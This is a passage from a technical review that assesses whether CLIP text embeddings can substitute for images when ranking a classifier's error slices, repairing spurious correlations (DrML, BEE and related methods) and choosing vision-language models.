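Spearman correlations are easier to interpret when converted into the chance that text scores correctly identify the weaker of two randomly chosen slices. If text scores and accuracies follow a joint bell curve, this chance is about 73% on Waterbirds, 70% on FairFace and 75% on the shapes, compared with 50% for random guessing. Plain texts scored as right or wrong reach about 53% on FairFace. Using 20 generated images per slice gives 71% on Waterbirds, 65% on FairFace and 66% on the shapes.

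A tester can therefore use the ranking to decide which contexts to check first, but a single comparison between two contexts isn't conclusive. DrML sorts slices from both classes into one list, and comparisons within a class are more reliable because a uniform gap can't distort them.

The Waterbirds correlation could understate how well text predicts accuracy. The validation set has 1,199 photographs for 800 combinations of species and place, or about 1.5 each. If the team treated each combination as a slice, as their description suggests, the "actual accuracy" of most slices was 0, 0.5 or 1, and even a perfect predictor would have had a correlation well below 1. FairFace has nearly 90 photographs per slice and the shapes dataset has about 240 images per slice, so small slices are a weaker explanation for imperfect correlations there.

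But the same shortage of photographs makes it doubtful that the correlation reflects any fine detail. Suppose a score used only the classifier's true accuracy on each of the four combinations of bird type and background, ignoring individual species and places. With one photograph per slice, it would have a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with the slice accuracies. With two, the correlation would be 0.68, the figure that Zhang and colleagues report for text. Almost all of the reported correlation could therefore come from the classifier's lower accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background.

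Recovering that fact without any test photographs is still an achievement. However, the correlation gives no real evidence that text can rank gulls against pelicans, or bamboo forest against broadleaf forest, which is what a developer would want from a list of 800 contexts. Computing the correlation separately within each of the four groups would test this directly.

Zhang and colleagues also state that the strength of the correlation doesn't depend on which attributes the tester selects. That can't be right in general, because the attributes define the slices and the correlation depends on the slices. If a tester added attributes that CLIP's text encoder handles badly, the agreement with photographs would fall.

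### Repairing the classifier with text

DrML's last step continues training the classifier for ten epochs on the embeddings of probe texts from the error slices, paired with their correct labels. On Waterbirds, the team compared this with training a classifier from scratch on text alone and with two methods that use photographs.

One of these was JTT, the method introduced in *Just Train Twice*. It trains a classifier, then trains a second one with each example the first misclassified counted several times (20 in this case). The other was GroupDRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. It requires someone to label the background of every training photograph.

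| Group | Original | Repaired with text | Text alone | JTT | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Landbird on water | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Landbird on land | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Text repair raised accuracy by 23 points on waterbirds on land and 17 on landbirds on water, and barely lowered it on the other groups. The paper says that this outperforms JTT, which is true on three of the four groups. JTT is ahead on waterbirds on land, the group that determines worst-group accuracy, but only by four photographs out of 133, so it would be fairer to call that a tie. GroupDRO did much better than either method on this group, which suggests that the background labels are worth having if a team can get them.

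On FairFace, the repair raised accuracy on Black faces from 90.0% to 90.8%, which is roughly a dozen more faces classified correctly. JTT lowered it to 89.2%. There was little to repair, so this result is weak evidence.

A successful repair is limited evidence for the diagnosis, because training on sentences in which birds and backgrounds are balanced reduces a classifier's reliance on the background whether or not the tester ranked the contexts correctly. The classifier trained on text alone involved no diagnosis, yet it did as well as the repaired one on waterbirds on land.

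Park, Jeong and Moon (2023), in *TLDR*, replicated the repair on Waterbirds with the same version of CLIP. It raised worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 54.8%, very close to the original result.

Replacing the species and place names with 800 words from a language model lowered worst-group accuracy to 47.1%. Filtering those words down to 545 raised it to 73.1%, about level with GroupDRO in the original experiment. Average accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 96.1% before any repair. The same filter removed 23 of DrML's 204 words and raised its result to 59.5%.

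The filter keeps a word only if CLIP places it nearer to its own class name than to the other. For bird words, the classifier under repair must also assign the word to the right class. This makes sense for training, since a word that the encoder misplaces would train the classifier incorrectly. The filter would be a bad idea in a diagnosis, because it discards the birds that the classifier gets wrong, including any that it would also get wrong in photographs.

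Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training*, instead used text to tune the prompts of a zero-shot classifier. A language model wrote separate descriptions of birds and backgrounds, which the team combined into 10,000 balanced captions. With a larger version of CLIP, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 45.3% to 71.5%, and to 87.8% when the classifier had to name the background as well as the bird. The paper reports identical Waterbirds results for a second encoder at the 71.5% stage, which looks like a copying error. On CelebA's real photographs, the full method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 85.3%.

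Yang and colleagues also found that text is not always a reliable stand-in for photographs. When the classifier had to name only the bird, its loss on text kept falling during training while its loss on photographs rose. They attribute this to the class names, which appear in the captions and let the classifier succeed by matching words. Probe texts have a similar weakness because they also name the species.

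Yang and colleagues chose when to stop training by checking worst-group accuracy on labelled photographs, and Park and colleagues did the same by default. A team with no photographs therefore could not expect quite the same results. Zhang and colleagues used only text to make this choice, which may be one reason their gains were smaller.

### Later tests of the ranking

The closest follow-up to the diagnostic method is *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023). They adapted the method to classifiers that are not built on CLIP and tested it on Waterbirds and on the real photographs of CelebA and NICO++. They extracted keywords from image descriptions generated by a language model, rather than starting from a dataset's own attributes, and ranked the keywords by how much each one changed the classifier's accuracy on text.

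The main measure, precision at 10, takes the ten photographs that CLIP matches most strongly to a flagged keyword and gives the fraction that come from a context known to be difficult for the classifier. The method scored 0.95 on Waterbirds, 1.0 on CelebA and 0.56 on NICO++, compared with 1.0, 1.0 and 0.62 for FACTS, which needs labelled photographs. These are good results, but the score counts only the best-matching keyword for each difficult context. The method flags 36 keywords per class, and the others could all be false alarms without affecting the score.

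Jiang and colleagues tested this by measuring the classifier's accuracy on the photographs closest to individual keywords. Accuracy was generally lower for the keywords flagged from text, but some flagged keywords did not have low accuracy. The team attributes these exceptions to ambiguous words and imperfect adaptation to the classifier. They don't report a correlation between text scores and accuracy, so their result can't be compared directly with the 0.56 to 0.70 reported by Zhang and colleagues.

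Precision also depended on the source of the keywords. On NICO++, words taken from captions of the actual photographs did best at every number of candidates. With 100 candidates, precision was 0.70 for caption words, 0.56 for common words from Wikipedia and 0.53 for keywords from the language model. The language model's keywords did slightly worse than the Wikipedia words with 50 or 100 candidates but better with 200 (0.56 against 0.45) and 400 (0.55 against 0.50).

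No published work appears to have repeated the slice-correlation test on a newer encoder such as SigLIP 2 or on natural photographs other than FairFace. Later papers have tended to build on the idea without checking it. For example, *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) cites cross-modal transferability as its reason for retraining a CLIP-based classifier on text. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares its method for finding error slices with Domino and three other methods, but not with DrML.

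## Using text to name suspects and images to confirm them

A ranking that picks the weaker of two contexts about three times in four is accurate enough to help a tester choose which pictures to look for, but not to establish where a classifier fails. On this view, testers should use text only to identify suspect contexts, then use images to check whether those contexts really cause errors.

Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues presented the fullest version of the idea in *WASP* (2024), and renamed their method BEE in the revised paper, *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2026). BEE takes its candidates from captions of the training photographs and looks for them in the classifier's weights. Unlike DrML, it doesn't need a tester's list of suspects, and unlike Bias-to-Text, it doesn't need a set of misclassified photographs.

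The team's web page, bit-ml's *bee aware of spuriousness*, describes the output as a shortlist of concepts to stress-test. The paper goes further and calls any concept that passes the cut-off a spurious correlation.

### How BEE draws up its list

1. Embed the class names with CLIP's text encoder and use these embeddings as the starting weights of a linear probe. At this point the probe is a zero-shot classifier.
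2. Train the probe on the embeddings of labelled photographs, keeping the encoder frozen. Rescale each class's weight vector to length one after every update.
3. Run a captioning model over the training photographs and extract key phrases from the captions.
4. Remove anything related to a class, using a language model and WordNet, a dictionary that records which words are kinds of which others. "Bird in a bamboo forest" becomes "bamboo forest".
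5. Embed each remaining concept as text. Its score for a class is its dot product with that class's weights, minus its lowest dot product with any class's weights.
6. Sort the concepts for each class by score and smooth the resulting curve. Draw a straight line from the highest score to the lowest, and cut the list where the curve falls furthest below the line.

Steps 2 and 3 use photographs, and the others use only text and weights. BEE therefore needs the training set, while DrML no longer needs it once the classifier is trained. BEE does not need photographs that break the correlation, such as waterbirds on land.

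On Waterbirds, BEE started from 294 candidates and kept 22 for landbirds and 21 for waterbirds. It counts "forest floor", "forest of bamboo" and "forest" separately, so there are far fewer distinct suspects. The less obvious ones include "lifeguard" for waterbirds and "platform" for landbirds.

### Why the score is a margin on text

For a linear classifier, step 5 is very close to what DrML does. Let y be the text embedding of a concept, let k be the class under examination, and let j be the class that scores lowest on y. The BEE score is then

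wₖ·y − wⱼ·y = (wₖ − wⱼ)·y

This is the margin of class k over class j when the classifier receives the concept's text in place of a photograph. With two classes, the score is the ordinary margin for the predicted class and zero for the other.

"Forest floor" scores 0.056 for landbirds. The team divides scores by CLIP's temperature of 1/100, which gives a margin of 5.6, so the probe would classify the words "forest floor" as a landbird with 99.6% probability. DrML's probe texts also name a bird, so each prediction can be checked against a correct answer. BEE's concepts don't name a bird, so the score measures how strongly the forest shifts the prediction towards a class, but not whether that shift is large enough to outweigh the bird.

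Subtracting one class's score from another's also removes anything that their weights have in common. Write each weight vector as wₖ = a + vₖ, where a is the part that all classes share. Then

(wₖ − wⱼ)·y = (vₖ − vⱼ)·y

and a has dropped out. The classes' shared response to the modality gap g, which is a·g, drops out with it.

The shared part is probably large in BEE, because the weights start as text embeddings, which lie close together on one side of the modality gap. Training does little to change this. For a photograph x, the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to wₖ is (pₖ − tₖ)x, up to a constant, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The probabilities and the targets each sum to one, so the gradients sum to zero across classes, and plain gradient descent never moves the average weight vector. BEE uses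 a variant of gradient descent and rescales the weights, so this is only approximately true. If the shared part were not subtracted, phrases that resemble class names in general could top every list.

The text score is the margin a photograph would give plus an extra term, −(vₖ − vⱼ)·g, because the classes respond differently to the gap. With two classes, a uniform gap shifts every concept's score by the same amount, so the concepts stay in the same order, as DrML's contexts did, but some can move from one class's list to the other's.

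This may have happened on CelebA, where BEE found no suspects for blond hair. Păduraru and colleagues call that appropriate because, they say, feminine features don't incline the model either way. However, in the list for non-blond hair, "hat" scores 0.122, and "large" and "close" score almost the same. "Large" has no obvious connection to hair colour. A constant offset would explain both the odd words and the empty list, and it would hide any concept that did pull towards blond hair. Centring the embeddings before scoring would be an easy way to test for an offset.

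The team tried partly closing the gap by subtracting half of it from the embeddings and rescaling them. They then added the flagged concepts to a zero-shot classifier's prompts and measured worst-group accuracy. This accuracy was 48.7% on Waterbirds with the gap partly closed and 50.3% with it left open, and the difference on CelebA was smaller. That fits the argument that comparing classes already removes most of the harm. But the test is indirect, because it measures how useful the concepts are in prompts, not whether BEE assigned them to the right class.

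With 1,000 classes, it also matters which class's score the method subtracts. The bit-ml page subtracts the highest score among the other classes, while the paper subtracts the lowest. Under the page's formula, a concept can have a positive score for at most one class. The published ImageNet lists must come from the paper's formula, because "crochet blanket in a square" has positive scores for two classes, 0.236 for crosswords and 0.336 for doormats. The trained classifier therefore associates crochet more strongly with doormats than with crosswords, even though crochet fills much of the crossword list.

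The paper's stated aim is to find concepts similar to one class and not to all the others, but its formula ensures only that at least one class is a poor match, which is a weak requirement when there are 999 other classes. The page's formula is closer to that aim, though it would miss a concept that matches two similar classes equally well.

BEE is also limited because it scores the final weights, not the change that training made to them. The embedding of "fire truck" presumably lay near that of "firefighter" before the probe saw any photographs. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) cites a related finding by Kazmierczak and colleagues that concepts absent from an image but suggested by its content get CLIP scores comparable to those of concepts that are present. A high BEE score could therefore reflect an association that CLIP already had, one that the probe learned from its training data, or both. Subtracting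 each concept's score before training from its final score would separate the two. The source of the association matters for repairing the training data, but not for predicting whether the classifier will fail.

### Firemen, newspapers and shrimp

To show that the concepts BEE flags cause errors, the team applied it to a CLIP classifier trained on ImageNet and tested three of the flagged concepts on generated images. For each test, they used FLUX.1-dev to generate pictures of an ImageNet class, such as peafowl, with and without a concept that BEE had tied to a different class, such as firemen. Firemen are not an ImageNet class, so "peafowl" remained the correct label for a picture of firemen and a peafowl. The team generated 1,000 images for each prompt and checked by hand that they matched the prompt.

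| Correct class | Added concept | Correct without it | Correct with it | Suspected wrong class, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The classifier never predicted the suspected wrong class when the concept was absent. The peafowl result is the most convincing because nearly all the errors were predictions of the class that BEE had identified. Clutter or flaws in the generated images could lower accuracy, but they are unlikely to make the classifier label 93% of peafowl images as fire trucks.

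The other two cases are harder to interpret. The classifier assigned more than half of the images with shrimp or a newspaper to some third class, so much of the loss of accuracy has another cause. The newspaper prompt also puts the dog in the lap of a man in a chair, and the classifier recognised under half of these dogs to begin with. The team didn't add any concepts with low BEE scores for comparison. Adding nurses beside a peafowl, for example, would have shown how much accuracy falls when any group of people appears with the bird.

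The size of the effect also depends on the source of the images. The team repeated the peafowl test with 40 images from GPT-4o, half of them with a firefighter. Accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, and every error was "fire truck". This confirms the direction of the effect. But a true accuracy of 5% is very unlikely to produce 50% on 20 images, so the two generators must differ in something that affects the classifier. The paper also reports that news photographs gave the same result as GPT-4o, but it doesn't include the number of photographs.

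Other ImageNet classifiers, many of them unrelated to CLIP, also made errors on these pictures. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, also got every plain peafowl right but only 30.1% of those with firemen. A newer set of weights for the same network scored 80.1%. Păduraru and colleagues conclude that even large transformers such as ViT-L/16 are heavily influenced by the firemen, and one version of that network fell to 55.9%. But two other versions scored 92.1% and 97.4%, and both versions of the larger ViT-H/14 stayed above 99%. Good training seems to remove most of this weakness. The paper reports only accuracy for these networks, so we don't know how many of their errors were predictions of "fire truck".

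The team could also have embedded the sentence "firemen and a peafowl" and compared the classifier's scores for fire truck and peafowl. That would have taken seconds and shown whether DrML's method predicts the flip before anyone generates a picture. The paper doesn't report the result of this comparison.

### Training without counterexamples

The Waterbirds experiments test BEE's main claimed advantage, that it works even when the training data contains no counterexamples to the correlation. The team removed all waterbirds on land and all landbirds on water from the training data. An ordinary linear probe trained on the remaining images had a worst-group accuracy of 43.2%.

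They then trained a probe with an extra penalty. For each flagged concept b, with text embedding y_b, the penalty is proportional to the average over classes of

(wₖ·y_b − m_b)²

where m_b is the average of wⱼ·y_b over all the classes j. The penalty is zero when every class responds equally to the concept. In the two-class case, it pushes the margin on the word "forest" towards zero.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
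|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| GroupDRO | 38.9% | 8.1% | 18.7% |
| Penalty on random concepts | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
| Penalty on BEE's concepts | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

GroupDRO doesn't help because the groups it would protect are missing. BEE's concepts raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14.7 points. Random concepts from the filtered list raise it by 3.4, so about 11 points of the gain come from choosing the right concepts. Concepts from a rival method, in which a language model reads captions and proposes suspects, raise it to 50.4%.

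This is better evidence for the link between text and images than the prompts were. The penalty only changes how the classifier responds to certain words, yet accuracy on photographs improves. The direction for the word "forest" in the joint space must therefore overlap a good deal with the direction in which forest photographs differ from others.

The results on CelebA are much weaker, with a gain of 0.8 points that is within the variation between runs. BEE had flagged "man" for non-blond hair, the known spurious correlation in this dataset, so naming the suspect correctly was not enough to repair the classifier. CivilComments consists of online comments labelled as offensive or not. The probe there uses a text encoder, and its inputs and concepts are both text, so the large gain is not evidence about the modality gap.

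The paper's other quantitative test adds the flagged concepts to zero-shot prompts, such as "a photo of a waterbird in the forest", and scores each class by its best-matching prompt. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rises from 35.2% to 50.3%, compared with 48.1% using Bias-to-Text's keywords. The result is decent, but the test uses a zero-shot classifier, not the trained probe whose weights BEE examined. It shows that the words describe the dataset's backgrounds well, but not whether the probe relies on each of them.

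### How many suspects cause errors

For a tester, the most important number is the share of flagged concepts that turn out to cause errors. Păduraru and colleagues don't report it in the main text or the appendices. Filtering left 368,170 candidates for ImageNet, and they describe the results for three. They don't say how they chose those three or whether others failed.

The three examples show that BEE can find serious errors, but they appear to have been chosen, so they put almost no limit on how often it raises false alarms. Even if they had been a random sample, three successes out of three would be compatible with a hit rate as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level.

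The published lists suggest that false alarms are common. The top two concepts for "bald eagle" are "osprey flying" and "osprey". An osprey is a similar-looking bird of prey, and a classifier without an osprey class may reasonably call one an eagle, which is a different problem from relying on an irrelevant background. The next three concepts are all about American flags and seem much more likely to reveal that kind of reliance. Eight of the top twelve concepts for "coffeemaker" mention a kettle, including "kettle kettle kettle kettle", and "sharpie" ranks third for "ballpoint pen".

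The paper acknowledges that weak filtering could let such words through, but says this didn't happen at scale. That is hard to accept given the ImageNet lists. The team filtered them with WordNet alone, without the language model, and calls them "top class-neutral concepts", so it may not regard every entry as a finding. But a developer would still have to work through these lists.

The team could have estimated a hit rate with the effort it spent on the three examples. It checked 6,000 images, 1,000 for each of six prompts. A fall from 100% to 5% is obvious in 20 images, so 6,000 images would have covered 150 concepts, with 20 images containing the concept and 20 without it for each. The team could have drawn half of the concepts at random from the flagged ones and half from the unflagged ones.

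The unflagged half would matter because checking with images removes only false alarms. If the text step misses a cue, nobody generates images to check it, and the error stays hidden. BEE can miss a cue because the captioning model omitted it, the filter removed it, or its score fell below the cut-off. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and add that CLIP's embeddings may lose some fine visual detail entirely.

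In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, an earlier search of ImageNet, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) reported how many candidate features they checked as well as how many they judged spurious. They analysed the features that contribute to each class's score in a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. They split the variation among a class's training images into components and showed a person ten components for each of the 1,000 classes. For each component, the person saw the five photographs that activated it most, an image generated to activate it, and heat maps of the relevant regions. Labelling took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 components from 233 classes remained, about 3% of the 10,000 shown.

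That 3% is the share that two people judged spurious, so it isn't a rate of confirmed errors either. But Neuhaus and colleagues also define a spurious feature as harmful if it is enough to trigger the class when the class object is absent, and they looked for real photographs where this happens. Four ImageNet models labelled pictures of a bird feeder with no bird as "hummingbird", and some of these pictures showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class. The method used no text encoder and required a person to look at pictures for every class.

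### Suspects from a network's internal concepts

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for suspects inside the network instead of comparing its final weights with words. Their method applies to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them through a stack of layers. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of each layer's computation using only a few active features at a time. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as wheels or a colour, and a person can name them by looking at the photographs that activate them most.

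The transcoder's weights show how strongly one feature feeds another. For features s and t, the connection is the dot product of what s writes to the layers in between and what t reads. Chen and colleagues multiply this by the share of cases in which both features are active, because unrelated features can have a large connection but never be active together. They call the resulting map a global concept circuit. To check it, they replaced the ten most strongly connected concepts for a class with their average values. Over 50 ImageNet classes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while it was 66% when they replaced random concepts instead.

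To find spurious correlations, Chen and colleagues take the feature with the most influence on a class and look for others that contribute strongly to it but are rarely active in images of that class. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, this picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Both match earlier findings by Neuhaus and colleagues, which is reassuring, but the paper shows only these two classes. BEE's evidence has the same weakness, though BEE did produce suspects that nobody had reported before. Chen and colleagues believe their work is the first to try to find spurious correlations without domain knowledge, although the BEE team had published an attempt two years earlier.

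The criterion seems doubtful. It counts a feature as causal if the feature contributes strongly to the class and often appears with it. Water appears with most waterbirds, both in the Waterbirds training set and in nature, so the method would probably treat water as a legitimate feature of waterbirds. The rule suits cues that appear in a minority of a class's images, such as bird feeders, but is likely to miss the strongest correlations. BEE's filter uses the meaning of a word instead, so it can easily separate water from the bird.

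Chen and colleagues also removed background features from a CLIP probe on Waterbirds. They found the features active for birds on water and those active for birds on land, kept the ones common to both, and neutralised the rest. Accuracy rose from 48% to 71% for waterbirds on land and fell from 98% to 95% for landbirds on land. The method requires knowing the background of the training images, so it can only repair a correlation that someone has already identified.

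The paper doesn't report accuracy for landbirds on water, which makes the repair harder to judge. A classifier that had simply become more likely to predict "waterbird" would also gain accuracy on waterbirds and lose a little on landbirds, and the loss would show up in landbirds on water. Neutralising random active features lowered accuracy to 22% for waterbirds on land and raised it to 100% for landbirds on land, so this kind of intervention clearly can shift the balance between the classes.

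The evidence that other recent methods work also comes from known cases. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) breaks CLIP's weight matrices into separate directions, assigns concepts to them without using images, and switches off the directions related to backgrounds. *SPELUNKA* (2026) searches unlabelled image collections for unanticipated associations. In a check on Waterbirds, it recovered "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" without bird or background labels. These concepts appear often enough in the images to be candidates, but that doesn't show that a particular classifier uses them.

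## The case that text is a poor substitute for images

The best evidence against using sentences in place of photographs comes from the related problem of choosing a model. Dozens of CLIP-like models are free to download, and someone who wants to sort satellite images by land type has to pick one. The reliable way is to test every model on labelled satellite images. If sentences were good substitutes for images, a written description of the task would be enough to choose the model. Researchers have tested this approach on far more models and datasets than anyone has used to test the ranking of error slices, and the results are mostly poor.

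### Choosing a model from a description of the task

In *LOVM* (Language-Only Vision Model Selection), Zohar, Huang and colleagues (2023) set up the problem of choosing a vision model for a dataset without seeing its images. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on DrML, and the paper cites cross-modal transferability as a reason to think that text might be enough. They measured the zero-shot accuracy of 35 models on 23 datasets, which include pets, road signs, satellite images, retina scans and handwritten digits. For each dataset, a selection method has to rank the models and predict their accuracy from the class names, a short description of the task and the models' results on the other datasets.

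Their main use of text as a substitute for images has four steps.

1. Ask GPT-3.5 for 50 "long and confusing" captions for each class.
2. Embed the captions with the text encoder of the model under test, and add random noise to the embeddings.
3. Classify the captions with that model's zero-shot classifier. The share it gets right is its text accuracy.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts image accuracy from text accuracy on the other datasets, then apply it to this one.

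The method uses noise and confusing captions because captions are otherwise too easy to classify. Without noise, text accuracy was close to perfect for many models and datasets, so it was of little use for comparing them. Agreement with image accuracy improved as noise increased to a standard deviation of 0.1 and got worse beyond that, but finding this setting required real images.

The team also tried scores for how well a text encoder separates the classes. One of these is the average similarity between each class name and the other class name closest to it. The table compares both kinds of text score with a simple rule based on each model's ImageNet accuracy.

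| Information used | Top-five recall | Kendall correlation | Mean error of predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.228 |
| Text classification scores | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.182 |
| Class-separation scores | 0.27 | −0.01 | 0.145 |
| ImageNet accuracy and text classification | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.182 |
| ImageNet accuracy and class separation | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.145 |

Top-five recall is the share of the five best models that the method places in its top five. Random guessing would give 0.14. The Kendall correlation is the share of model pairs the method ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly.

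Text classification found only about one of the five best models for each dataset, while ImageNet accuracy found two or three. ImageNet accuracy is itself a poor guide, because model rankings vary a great deal between datasets. In a later test of 43 models on the same datasets, a model's best and worst ranks were almost 39 places apart on average. Adding text classification to ImageNet accuracy raised recall from 0.50 to 0.52, or about two more correct models across all 23 datasets.

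Text does better in the last column, but the comparison favours it. The ImageNet rule assumes that a model scoring 70% on ImageNet will also score 70% on retina scans, whereas the text scores are converted into predictions with a formula fitted to other datasets. Still, Zohar and colleagues report that their predictions explain 55% of the variation in accuracy, so the text scores do contain information. That information is probably about which tasks are hard rather than which models are good, since the class-separation scores could hardly rank models at all.

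### How badly text ranks the models

The Kendall correlation of 0.06 makes text look worse than it is. The benchmark computes the correlation only over models that appear in both the predicted and the true top five, and counts it as zero if there are fewer than three. A method that usually finds only one or two of the right models will therefore score zero on most datasets, however it orders the models. When Zohar and colleagues used overall accuracy as the target, the class-separation scores had a non-zero correlation on only one of the 23 datasets, the flowers dataset.

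Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Rank Pre-trained Vision-Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, instead computed the correlation over the whole list of models. With 31 CLIP models and ten datasets, it was 0.32 for text classification and 0.17 for class separation. A correlation of 0.32 means that the better of two models can be identified from text 66% of the time. This is not far below the 70% to 75% accuracy that DrML's scores would have in identifying the weaker of two contexts, so the two lines of research differ less in their results than their headline figures imply.

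Unlabelled images work much better than text for ranking models. Ranking them by their average confidence on images from the task gave a correlation of 0.55, or 78% of model pairs in the right order. Ding and colleagues propose a method that checks whether the classes are arranged the same way in the image embeddings as in the embeddings of their names. Its correlation was 0.62, or 81% of pairs. A team that can get unlabelled images therefore has little reason to rank models with captions.

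The results for individual datasets also suggest that captions leave out how the images look. Text classification had a correlation of 0.46 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but −0.05 on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Both datasets have the digits 0 to 9 as classes, so they differ mainly in how the digits look. The correlation was also close to zero on pets and on flowers, where a caption that names the breed or species states an answer that is hard to see in a photograph.

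Ding and colleagues found that the text scores were sensitive to the captions the language model produced. They left these methods out of their other two experiments because they couldn't be sure of reproducing them fairly.

### Correcting the gap class by class

Yi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bridge the Modality and Capability Gaps in Vision-Language Model Selection*, attribute much of the failure to the modality gap. They generated 50 texts for each ImageNet class, measured 43 models' accuracy on those texts, and found that it matched the models' true accuracy poorly. The gap also differed from class to class, so they doubted that a single correction would be enough. In ImageNet, the gap between an image and its class name had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with the mean gap for its class, but 0.68 with the mean gap for the whole dataset.

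Measuring a class's gap requires images of that class, which the tester doesn't have. SWAB (VLM Selection With gAp Bridging) instead estimates the gap from similar classes in other datasets.

1. For each class i that does have images, average the image embeddings and subtract the embedding of the class name. This is the class's gap vector gᵢ. Each model under test has its own set of these vectors.
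2. Compare every class that has images with every new class, using a separate text encoder that has nothing to do with the models under test. The less alike two names are, the higher the cost of borrowing from one for the other.
3. Give each class with images an equal share of a total weight of one, and require each new class to receive an equal share. Find the cheapest way to move the weight from the first group to the second. This is an optimal transport problem, and its solution is a table of amounts γᵢⱼ moved from class i to new class j.
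4. Estimate the gap of new class j as K Σᵢ γᵢⱼ gᵢ, where K is the number of new classes. Multiplying by K makes the weights for each new class add up to one.
5. Add this estimate to the embedding of every caption for class j, then compute the text scores as before.

Suppose the classes with images are pelican, gull and sparrow, and the new classes are heron and finch. Each class with images has a third of the total weight, and each new class must receive half. The method assigns all of the pelican's weight to the heron and all of the sparrow's to the finch. Both new classes are still a sixth short, so the method splits the gull's weight equally between them. The heron's estimated gap is then two thirds pelican and one third gull, and the finch's is two thirds sparrow and one third gull. A finch has little in common with a gull, but the method has to place all of the gull's weight somewhere.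 Yi and colleagues limit this problem by first discarding any class whose name isn't reasonably similar to that of at least one new class.

When models were ranked using only scores computed from the generated text, the correction raised top-five recall from 0.22 to 0.37 and the Kendall correlation from 0.06 to 0.08. Random guessing among the 43 models would give a recall of 0.12, but ImageNet accuracy alone reached 0.44 in the same tests.

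Combining text scores with ImageNet accuracy gave a recall of 0.45 without any correction, 0.44 with one gap vector per dataset and 0.47 with one per class. Using a vector per class instead of per dataset identified three or four more correct models over 23 datasets. This suggests that differences between the class gaps matter more for recall than what the gaps share, though the effect is small. The complete method also ranks models by their accuracy on images of similar classes and averages that ranking with the one from text, which raised recall to 0.50.

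It isn't clear how much of SWAB's gain comes from correcting the distortion caused by the modality gap. The original procedure tests zero-shot classifiers with text, so a model's image encoder has no influence on its text accuracy. SWAB's gap vectors come from real images, so they add information about each model's image encoder. That information could improve the ranking even if the modality gap caused no distortion.

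### Leakage, and a method that doesn't treat text as images

Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, found that both earlier methods had been evaluated using some information about the answers. The scores that go into each method's formula are chosen by testing which combination works best, and the earlier papers had included the target dataset in those tests. Both methods also used ImageNet accuracy as an input, even though ImageNet was one of the datasets to be predicted. Fixing both problems lowered recall from 0.44 to 0.41 and Kendall correlation from 0.27 to 0.18 for the method of Zohar and colleagues. For SWAB, recall fell from 0.50 to 0.47 and Kendall correlation from 0.32 to 0.28. The average drop across the four figures was 14.3%.

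They also argue that recall and Kendall correlations are the wrong measures, since a user will deploy only one model. They instead use regret, the accuracy of the best available model minus that of the chosen one. Their method picks the model with the highest weighted average accuracy on other datasets, giving more weight to datasets that resemble the new task.

It judges this resemblance from text in three ways. A language model assigns each task to a type of image, such as medical or aerial, and a text encoder compares the class names. It also compares how finely the classes divide their subject. The models under test never process any of this text, and all the evidence about their accuracy comes from images.

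| How the model is chosen | Mean regret, 22 tasks (points) | Without retina scans (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average accuracy on other datasets (Kwon and colleagues) | 4.66 | 4.78 |
| Plain average accuracy on other datasets | 5.83 | 5.13 |
| Text scores and ImageNet accuracy (Zohar and colleagues) | 7.11 | 5.08 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 7.23 | 5.20 |
| SWAB (Yi and colleagues) | 7.39 | 5.40 |

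The method that never treats text as images has the lowest regret, and the plain average, which uses no text, beats both methods that treat text as images. Much of this difference comes from one dataset, retina scans. On it, Kwon and colleagues' method gave almost all the weight to the only other medical dataset and chose a model 2 points below the best, while the ImageNet rule chose one 50 points below. Without retina scans, the lowest-regret method's lead over Zohar and colleagues' method shrinks to 0.3 points, and the plain average loses its advantage.

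The winning method is also sensitive to its design. Leaving out the comparison of how finely the classes are divided raised its regret to 8.22, higher than that of every other method in the table. Ranking first across only 22 tasks is weak evidence that it would win on new ones.

The evidence that text scores add little is more convincing. The method of Zohar and colleagues chose the same model in 95% of cases, and SWAB did so in 81%, so the text rarely changed the decision. SWAB had better recall, but its regret was slightly higher than that of the method it was meant to improve, so it didn't make better choices.

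### Why ranking contexts is a different problem

These experiments compare different encoders on the same task. A tester looking for error slices compares different contexts within one classifier, and some errors that spoil the first comparison cancel in the second. To see which, write a classifier's accuracy on text as

text accuracy = image accuracy + b + d + e

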